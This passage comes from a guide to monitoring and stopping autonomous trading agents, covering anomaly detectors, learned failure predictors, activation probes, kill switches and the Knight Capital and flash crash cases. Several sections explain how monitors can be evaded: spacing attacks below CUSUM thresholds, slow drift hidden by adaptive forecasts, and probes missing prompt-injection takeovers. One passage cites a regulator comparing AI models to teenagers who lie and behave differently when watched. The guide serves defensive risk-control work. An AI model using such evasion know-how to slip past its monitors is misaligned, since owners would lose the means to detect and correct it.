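| Precedence | ¬B W A | The agent sends no live order (B) before its owner approves this version (A) |
| Response | □(A → ◇B) | A confirmation (B) follows every request to cancel an order (A) |

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". W means "weak until", which requires the part on its left to hold until the part on its right becomes true, or forever if the right part never does.

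A useful rule against repeated sales is: "After any trade, the agent sends no new order until the monitor has reconciled the position." In temporal logic, this is:

□(trade → (¬order W reconciled))

The sequence "trade, reconciled, order" follows the rule, but "trade, order" breaks it at the second event, and a gate connected to the monitor can block that order. The rule suits an agent that trades every few minutes. It would almost constantly block a market-making agent, which may have dozens of orders open and trade several times a second. For that agent, the designer could instead require a successful reconciliation within the last second.

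The response pattern needs a deadline before a monitor can use it. If a confirmation only has to arrive "eventually", an hour without one doesn't break the rule, because it could still arrive. If it has to arrive within two seconds, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as that time passes without one.

Mallozzi and colleagues tested their framework in 150 randomly generated grid worlds, simple environments in which an agent moves from square to square. The monitors, which ran only during training, blocked every violation, and the agent learned up to 55% faster because it also received a penalty for each attempt. This shows that the software enforced its rules correctly, but a designer still has to think of the right rules. An agent or an adversary can also act just outside them. For example, if a rule forbids cancelling a large buy order within five seconds of a sale, a spoofer can wait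 six seconds before cancelling it.

### Detect a change in trading costs

Change detection does not require a description of the fault. It tests whether a measurement has moved away from its usual level, even when each individual value looks normal. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest standardised slippage, meaning the actual slippage minus the forecast, divided by the usual size of the forecast error. The allowance k is the excess that the detector tolerates in each interval. S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

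Suppose the execution agent sells 1,282 shares every five minutes. Its forecast slippage is 1 cent a share, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 cents. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, eight intervals might look like this:

| Interval | Slippage in cents | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
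| 6 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

The alarm comes in interval 8. A simpler monitor, triggered only by a single value three standard deviations above forecast, would have raised none, although the agent paid about $203 more than forecast over the last six intervals.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, a standard approximation gives the average number of intervals before an alarm:

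(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) ÷ (2d²), where b = h + 1.166 and d is the true average of x minus k

When d is zero, the average is b². The table applies the formula to three kinds of problem that add 2 cents, 1 cent or half a cent to the cost of every share. Each loss is the extra cost per share multiplied by 1,282 shares and by the delay.

| Threshold h | Trading days between false alarms | 2 cents extra | 1 cent extra | Half a cent extra |
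|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 intervals, $210 | 27 intervals, $340 | 77 intervals, $490 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 intervals, $270 | 38 intervals, $490 | 142 intervals, $910 |
| 6 | 33 | 12 intervals, $320 | 51 intervals, $660 | 251 intervals, $1,610 |
| 8 | 245 | 16 intervals, $420 | 84 intervals, $1,080 | 738 intervals, $4,730 |

Suppose each false alarm costs $100 in staff time and delayed trades. A threshold of 4 produces about 57 more false alarms a year than a threshold of 8, which costs $5,700. If attacks cost the agent 2 cents a share, the lower threshold saves about $210 per attack, so it pays for itself only if there are nearly 30 such attacks a year. If attacks cost half a cent a share, two a year are enough.

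Large slippage errors tend to cluster on volatile days, which the formula doesn't account for, so real trading causes more false alarms than the table shows. The owner should therefore run the detector over the agent's own trading record and count the alarms before choosing a threshold. Dividing each error by an error size that reflects current volatility also helps.

### How losses stay below a threshold

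The smallest excess in the table does the most damage before the alarm, whichever threshold the owner chooses. An adversary can exploit this by attacking less often, because taking 2 cents a share in one interval out of four has nearly the same effect on the detector as taking half a cent in every interval. With a threshold of 8, that attack could continue for more than nine trading days on average before the alarm.

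A second detector on daily averages closes much of this gap. The average of 78 independent errors has a standard deviation of about 0.23 cents, so half a cent is more than two standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a daily detector would raise an alarm after three or four days, at a cost of less than $2,000. It would be far too slow to catch a software loop, so the owner needs both detectors.

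Slow drift is harder to detect if the forecast adapts to it. Suppose the agent's software re-estimates normal slippage every week from the previous week's trades, while true costs rise by 0.1 cents a share each week. The drift then never puts costs more than 0.1 cents a share above the forecast. At a threshold of 8, the detector would raise an alarm about once in 120 trading days, and staff could easily take it for a false one. After 20 weeks, the agent pays 2 cents a share more than at the start, or $2,000 a day on 100,000 shares.

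The monitor should therefore also compare costs with a fixed baseline that comes from the agent's last approved test and that only a person can change. A cap on total costs above that baseline, such as $5,000 a month, limits the damage from any pattern that avoids the detectors.

### Learn to predict failures

Both methods above respond to something that has already happened. A learned predictor estimates whether trouble is coming. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built an early example for agents that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from each available action. Their monitor needs these values but no other access to the agent's internals. It works in four steps:

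1. Run the trained agent many times and label each run safe or unsafe.
2. Group together states in which the Q-values fall into the same ranges. With ranges $5 wide, a state in which selling is worth $12 and waiting $7 belongs with one in which they are worth $14 and $9.
3. Record which groups each run visited, ignoring order and frequency.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose estimates the software averages, to predict from the groups visited so far whether a run will end unsafely.

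In one task, grouping reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups. During a live run, SMARLA updates the predicted probability at every step and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' predictions. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested this on 1,000 new runs of each of three standard tasks.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average share of run left at alarm |
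|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 71% |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 77% |
| Driving on a highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 45% |

The highway task is closest to a market because other vehicles affect the outcome and the agent observes only part of the road. In that task, the monitor missed a third of the collisions, more than half of its alarms were false, and an alarm left about three time steps to react. Waiting until the *lower* end of the interval passed 50% removed all 11 false alarms in the pole task but delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty, and adding more trees shrinks it even without more data.

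A version for trading would need several changes.

- **A definition of failure.** A collision is obvious, but a losing day may be bad luck. The label could be an attempted breach of a hard limit or a loss far above forecast.
- **Enough failures to learn from.** The training data for the three tasks contained between 215 and 279 unsafe runs each. An agent that fails on one day in 100 would need more than 20,000 days to produce that many, so most examples would have to come from a simulator and would include only failures that the simulator can produce.
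- **Other inputs.** SMARLA handles only agents that choose from a fixed list of actions and have Q-values. Many execution agents choose a quantity from a continuous range, and LLM agents have no Q-values.
- **The order of events.** The same eight actions can be spoofing or honest trading depending on their order, which SMARLA's standard features leave out.
- **A response to unfamiliar states.** SMARLA ignored groups of states that were absent from its training data, which worked because they were rare. In a market, a rising number of them is itself a warning.

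When an adversary's false bid misleads the agent, it also changes the agent's Q-values, so a bad purchase may look like a confident, ordinary one. The monitor therefore also needs independent data to check against, such as completed trades on another exchange.

False alarms also outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose a trading monitor performed as well as SMARLA did on the highway, and the agent failed on ten days out of 1,000. The monitor would catch about seven of the failures and raise about 48 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. Such alarms are reliable enough to justify a closer look or a temporary cut in order size, but not to justify selling the agent's holdings automatically.

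### Monitors for LLM agents

A monitor for an LLM agent can check the agent's actions or the calculations inside the model. *FinHarness* (2026) checks the actions of LLM agents in finance. Before each tool call, it gives the call five scores between 0 and 1, which cover the permissions involved, dangerous parameters, unusual values, warning signs in what the agent has read so far, and the order of recent calls. For example, a critical account change without a prior check scores 0.60, and a large amount scores 0.40.

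The monitor uses the highest of the five scores as the risk of the call, so four low scores cannot dilute a high one. However, several moderate warnings together count no more than the strongest. An unchecked change scores 0.60 on these two counts whether the amount is large or small. A designer who wants a large unchecked transfer to trigger an alarm by itself needs a separate rule for that combination.

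Other monitors use a language model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing its output. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict behaviour from these numbers. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 19 October 2026) describes a research system that "reads the mind" of LLM agents and flags when they are about to do something risky, which suggests a monitor of this type. Such a monitor would appeal to a trading firm because it could warn the firm before a bad trade loses money.

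The owner of an agent built on a commercial model usually cannot read its activations, so using a probe requires a model with downloadable weights or help from the provider. Probe readings also depend on context. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) examines activations associated with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. It combines them with the model's uncertainty and features of the current decision to predict the next action's risk. It labels actions as risky based on what happens in the environment, not on the monitor's output. A trading firm would similarly have to calibrate a probe on trading decisions, since a threshold from a coding task may mean little in trading.

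A probe that ranks dangerous cases well can still be a poor alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to take over a tool-using agent with hidden instructions. One probe scored a dangerous attempt higher than a safe one 92% of the time. But at the threshold set in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for at least 40 dangerous cases, so this detection result is somewhat uncertain. For two other probes, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%. On two other benchmarks, probes did better, detecting 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting.

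One reason for such failures is that false alarms accumulate. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, ten checks produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. An agent checked 78 times a day has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm that day. Keeping that daily chance to 5% requires a false alarm rate below 0.07% per check.

Gao also calculates how much normal data it takes to set a threshold. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of safe cases will trigger an alarm, the designer needs at least 59 independent safe cases. If each case is one trading day, that is almost three months of normal trading. The result holds only while the market resembles the period when the data was collected.

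A model calculates its activations from its inputs, so the activations contain no information beyond those inputs. Gao points out that an ideal monitor with the same inputs could therefore do at least as well as a probe that reads the activations, although the probe may find a useful signal with less computation. Before paying for access to a model's internals, a firm should compare the probe with a simple monitor that reads the same text and account data.

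### Who has to act, and how fast

An alarm limits a loss only if a person or a program responds in time. The owner can calculate the deadline by dividing the further loss they will accept by the rate of loss. If they will accept another $1,000, a fault that costs $500 a minute leaves two minutes to respond. Extra slippage of 2 cents a share costs the execution agent about $5 a minute, which leaves more than three hours.

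If the cause is unknown, the calculation should use the fastest loss the gate permits. With the earlier limits of 50 orders a minute, $20,000 an order and 2% on price, the agent could lose $20,000 a minute, so $1,000 lasts three seconds. No person can respond reliably in that time, so an unexplained difference from the broker's records has to trigger an automatic response, such as blocking every order that would increase a position.

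A plan for the $1 million account might look like this:

| Alarm | First response | Who receives it | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained difference from broker's records | Automatic | Operator on duty | 5 minutes |
| Order loop or broken sequence rule | Automatic | Operator on duty | 5 minutes |
| Stale or conflicting prices | Automatic | Operator on duty | 15 minutes |
| Slippage detector or jump in gate interventions | Person | Trader and risk staff | 15 minutes |
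| Unfamiliar market or learned prediction of failure | Automatic cut in order size | Trader and risk staff | 1 hour |
| Daily cost detector or rising concentration | Person | Owner and risk staff | Same day |

The last column shows how long the operator has to start investigating after an automatic response. For other responses, it shows how long the agent may continue normally before somebody makes a decision. Every urgent alarm needs a named recipient, a button to acknowledge it and a default action if nobody does. For example, an unanswered slippage alarm could go to a second person after five minutes and block new positions after 15. Without a default, a warning can go unanswered for hours, as one did at Citigroup.

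At least one person who receives the alerts should be outside the trading desk, since a trader may be reluctant to stop a profitable agent. The EU's RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds of an event. A retail customer has no second person to call and may be asleep, so any alarm that can't wait until morning needs an automatic response.

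The number of alarms also matters. If a firm runs 50 agents with 20 monitors each, and every monitor raises a false alarm once in 20 days, staff receive 50 false alarms a day. Grouping alarms by cause helps, because one failed price feed may trigger hundreds of them. The firm should also rehearse by creating a harmless fault without warning staff and timing their response. If the operator takes 12 minutes to respond and the deadline is five, the firm needs a faster process or an automatic response.

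FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, wants firms to strengthen governance, control what AI systems can access and monitor their operation, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026). It is examining how firms oversee autonomous AI and when a person should review its actions. In its Risk Monitor for 2026, FINMA warns that AI agents with access to sensitive data and business processes give attackers new ways in, and that firms have less and less time to react to cyberattacks (Inside IT, *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken*, 2026).

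FINMA also found that several institutions learned of intrusions into their systems only when business partners or customers told them, according to Ticinonews' *La Finma lancia l'allarme, in aumento i rischi per la finanza svizzera* (2026). The finding concerns cyber intrusions in general, but a firm that misses an intruder could also miss a tampered trading agent. Some firms may not know which agents they have. Oberson Abels' *FINMA Guidance 08/2024 Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary of earlier findings, notes that some institutions struggled to list all their AI applications and could not always tell whether purchased software contained AI. A firm can check for unlisted trading agents by asking its brokers for every set of credentials that can place orders, then matching each one to an agent, a monitor and a person on duty.

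The monitor can fail too, and a crashed monitor raises no alarms. The monitor should therefore send the gate a signal every second, and the gate should block new positions if five seconds pass without one. The monitor should send the signal only if its data is fresh, because otherwise a monitor running on a frozen price feed would appear to be working.

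## Stop the agent and deal with its open positions

A kill switch cancels an agent's open orders and prevents new ones, but it doesn't close the agent's existing positions. Those positions can keep losing money after the agent has stopped, so whoever responds to an alarm has to decide both how much of the agent's activity to stop and what to do with its positions.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | When it is the safer choice | What can still lose money |
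|---|---|---|
| Reduce limits | The alarm may be false, and the agent's records match the broker's | Bad trades of a smaller size |
| Permit only trades that lower risk | The records are right, but the agent is taking on too much | Selling too fast or at a manipulated price |
| Block new orders | The policy, the data or the records may be wrong | Orders that are already open |
| Cancel open orders | The open orders came from a loop or from false data | Existing positions, which may lose their stop-loss orders |
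| Close positions | Holding is likely to cost more than selling, for example with borrowed money | Market impact, or a sale based on a wrong record |

Closing every position sends large orders just when the owner has least reason to trust the system, even though it looks like the most cautious response. If the records show 1,000 shares but the account holds none, an order to close the position sells 1,000 borrowed shares.

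The kill switch should block new orders before it cancels open ones, or the agent may replace each order as it is cancelled. Some orders will also trade before the exchange processes the cancellation. If the agent has 20 open orders to buy 500 shares each and three of them trade in that time, the account will hold 1,500 more shares than it did when the alarm went off. The operator should wait for the exchange to confirm every cancellation and then fetch the holdings from the broker again.

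Cancelling every order can also remove a stop-loss order that protects shares the agent holds, so the operator may want to cancel only the buy orders. Some trading software allows this. CQG's *Emergency Controls* page lets a user cancel only buy orders or only sell orders, and limit the request to one account, contract or algorithm.

A response can also cover only part of what the agent does. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA describes responses ranging from stopping a single order, to barring an algorithm from one instrument, market or client, to withdrawing from the market altogether. If an agent trades 200 stocks and one price feed fails, blocking the stocks that depend on that feed is usually enough, but an error in the agent's position records puts every stock in doubt.

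### Half-finished hedges

Suppose an agent wants to buy $500,000 of one company's shares and sell short $500,000 of a rival's, so that a general fall in the market costs it little. The kill switch triggers after the agent has bought all the shares it wanted but shorted only $200,000 of the rival's. If both stocks then fall 4%, the account loses $20,000 on the purchase and gains $8,000 on the short sale, whereas the completed pair would have broken even.

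A rule that permits only orders that reduce a position will reject the missing $300,000 short sale, because that sale would increase an existing short position. The operator can instead sell $300,000 of the first stock, which leaves $200,000 on each side, and then reduce both sides together. The rule permits all these trades, and nobody has to rely on the faulty agent's plan.

Even a completed hedge may need more trades after the agent stops. An agent that has sold options usually has to keep trading the underlying stock as its price moves, so a position that was balanced when the agent stopped can be unbalanced an hour later. The owner needs a separate program, or a trader, that can take over the hedging.

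### Sell at once, sell gradually or hold

Suppose a stopped agent still holds 50,000 shares priced at $20 each, worth $1 million in total. About 50,000 shares of this stock normally trade every five minutes. Its daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily price change, is 2%. Assume that selling all the shares within five minutes lowers the average sale price by 1%, and that selling half as fast lowers it by half as much.

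One way to weigh market impact against the risk of a falling price is to estimate a loss that the owner would exceed only one time in 20:

bad-case loss = C ÷ T + 1.645 × s × √(T ÷ 3)

Here T is the number of five-minute intervals the sale takes, and C is the cost of selling everything in one interval, $10,000. s is the standard deviation of the position's value over one interval, $20,000 ÷ √78 ≈ $2,265. The factor 1.645 gives the one-in-20 loss if price changes follow a normal distribution. T is divided by 3 because steady selling leaves less and less of the position exposed to price changes.

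If liquidity falls so that only 5,000 shares trade every five minutes and the same sale has ten times the impact, C rises to $100,000.

| Choice | Impact cost, normal market | Bad-case loss, normal market | Impact cost, thin market | Bad-case loss, thin market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell within five minutes | $10,000 | $12,200 | $100,000 | $102,200 |
| Sell over 20 minutes | $2,500 | $6,800 | $25,000 | $29,300 |
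| Sell over two hours | $400 | $11,000 | $4,200 | $14,700 |
| Hold for a trading day, then sell over two hours | $400 | $35,000 | $4,200 | $38,700 |

Of these choices, selling over 20 minutes is best in the normal market. Selling over two hours is best in the thin market, where an emergency rule that always sells at once would cost about $100,000. If volatility also doubles, as it may well in a crisis, the best duration in the thin market drops from about 100 minutes to 65. A fixed liquidation speed will therefore be wrong in some markets, so the program that sells the position should recalculate the speed from current volume and volatility.

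Holding for a whole day is the worst choice in the normal market, but a short wait can make sense in the thin one. If buyers return after half an hour, the owner can then sell over 20 minutes, with a bad-case loss of about $12,600. If they don't return and the sale takes two hours, the bad-case loss is $18,100. Compared with starting the two-hour sale immediately, waiting saves $2,100 in the first case and costs $3,400 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the owner has good reason to expect buyers to return.

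A 10% participation cap would stretch the sale in the thin market to 100 intervals, more than a full trading day. The bad-case loss would be about $22,500, excluding any overnight price gap. The owner may want a higher cap for emergency sales, with approval from risk staff.

The calculation assumes that the price is as likely to rise as to fall, that the impact of each sale fades before the next one, and that nobody notices the sale. Traders who notice a slow, regular sale can trade ahead of it and make it more expensive. If the account has borrowed heavily, its owner may have no choice, because the broker can force a sale to protect its loan.

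### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it lost more than $460 million because nobody disconnected a faulty program for about 45 minutes. The program, an order router called SMARS, split customers' parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. SMARS contained no learned policy, but a trading agent that sends its own orders could fail in the same way.

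The fault began years earlier. Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Staff began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

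The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system began sending at around 8:01 on 1 August. They named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to find the fault afterwards.

Once the market opened, Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for each one, however many shares had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per customer order. The trades covered over 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

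The unwanted trades went into Knight's 33 Account, which held positions that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, for a total of $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost at once, because at the average pace positions grew by that amount in less than a second.

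Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing at the open, but their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight, like Citigroup ten years later, had not applied a suitable control it already had to the route that failed.

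Knight then made the fault worse by trying to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point, its technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Returning to the previous version is a common response to a faulty update, but those servers still contained Power Peg, so the flag now activated it there as well. Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If they had disconnected SMARS first, the failed repair would not have caused any more orders.

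Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes, averages about $10.2 million a minute. This isn't a measured rate, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the positions. The purchases and short sales nearly balanced, so a general market move would have cost Knight fairly little. But Knight's own orders had moved many of the individual prices. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. Such prices would tend to move back against Knight's positions once the orders stopped.

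Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the events of August 2012, without admitting or denying most of the findings. According to an SEC press release (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

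### What a kill switch needs

In the EU, Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (RTS 6) requires algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately, on any or all of the exchanges they use. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any chosen group of them, at once, although the firm does not need a single button or piece of software to do this.

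Article 12 covers orders but not positions. Article 14 partly fills that gap by requiring firms to have plans for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. A firm that cancels its orders and then sells everything at any price could comply with Article 12 but still break Article 14.

A kill switch for a trading agent should meet five conditions.

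1. It works without the agent's cooperation. It should run on a separate machine with its own credentials, and the agent should have no permission to change it. ESMA adds that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

2. Somebody on duty may use it without asking permission. That person needs written conditions for a stop, such as "an unexplained position above $50,000", so that nobody starts a debate while losses grow. RTS 6 requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill function or to be able to reach someone who does at all times. At least one person with this authority should be independent of the trader. In ESMA's view, the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders, and an IT department lacks the powers to challenge them.

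3. It covers every route to the market. These include orders held by a broker for later release, child orders from the broker's own algorithms, and any browser session in which the agent is logged in. Revoking the agent's access may leave its orders open, as it does at Interactive Brokers.

4. It works under realistic load. RTS 6 requires firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year and to include the kill function in their high-volume stress tests. A useful test opens orders on every route, triggers the switch, and measures the time until the last exchange confirms. It then sends a new order to check that the gate rejects it. Such a test can reveal conflicts between controls. If the gate allows 50 messages a minute and counts cancellations, withdrawing 200 orders takes four minutes, so the kill switch needs an exemption from the message limit.

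5. It stays on until a person decides to restart the agent. A switch that resets itself after ten minutes may release the same fault again.

The firm's own connection may fail when it needs the kill switch, so EU exchanges must run one too. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to do so. It must also be able to cancel them if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator suspends trading. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) sets out how the customer, the trading venue, the clearing house or the regulator can start this process on its BrokerTec platform. An operator should keep the exchange's emergency number to hand and call it at least once in a drill beforehand. A retail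 customer's nearest equivalent is the broker's app or telephone line, on a device that the agent cannot use.

### When to restart

RTS 6 has one explicit restart rule. After a set number of repeated automated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it on again. The regulation leaves firms to decide what that person should check. For a trading agent, a reasonable list would be:

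- The owner can explain the cause and has reproduced the fault in a test system.
- The broker's records match the agent's for trades, holdings, cash and open orders.
- Someone has decided what to do with every position the agent left behind.
- The repaired version has passed the tests that the fault would have failed, on every machine that will run it.
- A person outside the trading desk has approved the restart.

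The operator should check an LLM agent's memory separately. If a forged article caused the fault, the agent may have saved a summary that it will read again when it restarts. Erasing the whole memory is also risky. The crypto agent that gave away its tokens had lost its record of what it owned when its session restarted. The operator should remove only the false entries and load the current holdings from the broker.

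The agent should restart with small limits, as a new agent would. If nobody can find the cause of the fault, the owner has to choose between leaving the agent off and running it under limits so low that the owner could afford the same fault again. With a maximum loss of $500 a day, a restart may be the quickest way to learn what went wrong.

### Stopping the whole market

A firm's kill switch can't stop other firms' agents. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, that could restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models set off a crash. She raised this as a research question, not a proposed rule. The Bank is studying it with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements through Project Logos, which uses simulated markets to study AI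 agents that manage portfolios.

The idea has since gained some support within the Bank of England. On 30 September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that Governor Andrew Bailey wanted such a switch before regulation arrives. Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

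The best argument for a market-wide stop is that agents can cause a crash together without any of them breaking its own limits. Suppose 200 firms run agents that react to the same headline, and each sells $5 million of shares, well within its own rules. Together they sell $1 billion without triggering any firm's monitor, and only an exchange or a regulator can see the combined orders. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a similar point from the Financial Policy Committee, which said in November that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments even when each works as intended.

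The same argument is a problem for a stop aimed at "faulty" AI, because no model in this example is faulty. Exchanges can already halt trading when prices move too far, whoever caused the move, so a new tool would be useful only if it detected something that a price trigger misses. A general halt would also expose every participant, including those who don't use AI, to the problem of the half-finished hedge, and halts can cause other harm.

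A register of the model behind each trading algorithm seems more practical than a market-wide halt. EU firms must already be able to link each order to an algorithm, and exchanges must be able to cancel a member's orders after a regulator suspends trading, but Article 12 does not require a record of the model each algorithm uses. If 40 firms' agents depended on the same language model and an update made it misread prices, a regulator would need that record to stop those agents while everyone else kept trading. The register would cost far less than a wrongly triggered market-wide halt, though it would not help if different models reacted the same way.

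Breeden also said that relying on a "human in the loop" for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. For example, if a fast agent sends 50 orders a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the firm needs 25 reviewers working without a break. Reviewers in a hurry may also approve orders without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did when overriding hundreds of warnings with one click.

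Human approval lets a person reject an order that looks wrong even if no rule forbids it. This is practical for a portfolio agent that trades five times a week. For faster agents, a firm can reserve approval for rare decisions with large consequences, such as raising a limit, adding a new market or restarting after a stop.

People remain responsible for an agent's results even when they no longer approve each order. Wallstreetcn's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘* reports that Breeden, answering questions after the speech, compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. She added that a human must take responsibility for the model.

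There is still some time to settle these questions, because few firms give their agents broad autonomy. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 46% of financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, Business Quarter reports. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so the share of firms with highly autonomous trading agents could be lower. The Financial Policy Committee wants firms to strengthen safeguards as they give their agents more authority. But in January, the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

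## Look for losses that the limits themselves cause

A limit makes an agent sell, or stop selling, when some number reaches a threshold. If the sale moves that number, or if other traders know the threshold, the limit can cause a loss. Testing the limit alone will not reveal this problem, because the limit works as designed.

### When selling speeds itself up

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 pm, shortly before the steepest fall, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The sale took about 20 minutes, while such a sale normally took up to five hours,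 according to *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that quotes the official summary and press coverage.

A 9% target sounds cautious, but the program's own sales add to the volume. Suppose other people would trade 10,000 contracts a minute without the program, and each contract it sells leads short-term traders to pass contracts among themselves k more times. Total volume V then settles where

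V = 10,000 + (1 + k) × 0.09 × V

| Extra trades per contract sold (k) | Total volume per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 21,739 | 1,957 | 38 minutes |
| 9 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 8 minutes |

The program stays at 9% of volume in every row. Once k exceeds about 10, volume has no stable level and the sales grow every minute.

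CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) describes a similar loop. High-frequency traders, firms that often hold a position for only seconds, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, FOW reports. The E-Mini price fell about 3% in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, these firms traded with one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the program's rule counted all of this trading as volume.

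The fall spread to shares. In testimony to the US Senate, Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, said the Dow Jones index was down 3.9% at 2:42 and lost another 5.5% in the next five minutes. Its total fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger the trading halt then in force.

How much the program contributed is disputed. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the E-Mini price reached its low at 2:45. Over the same period, all the investors selling to reduce longer-term positions, including this firm, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, about 15 times their usual amount. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, objected that the program made more than half of its sales while the market was rising. That fits the figures, since the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell at the low. Investors reducing longer-term positions sold over 110,000 contracts during the 23-minute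 recovery, yet the price rose because buyers had returned.

The amount sold therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers. But this also shows that volume was the wrong measure for the rule to use, since it counts how often contracts change hands and is a poor guide to how many anyone wants to keep.

### How others profit from a forced sale

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled what happens when large traders know that one of them has to sell. In their model, the price depends on how many shares the large traders hold:

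p = µ − λ × (S − X)

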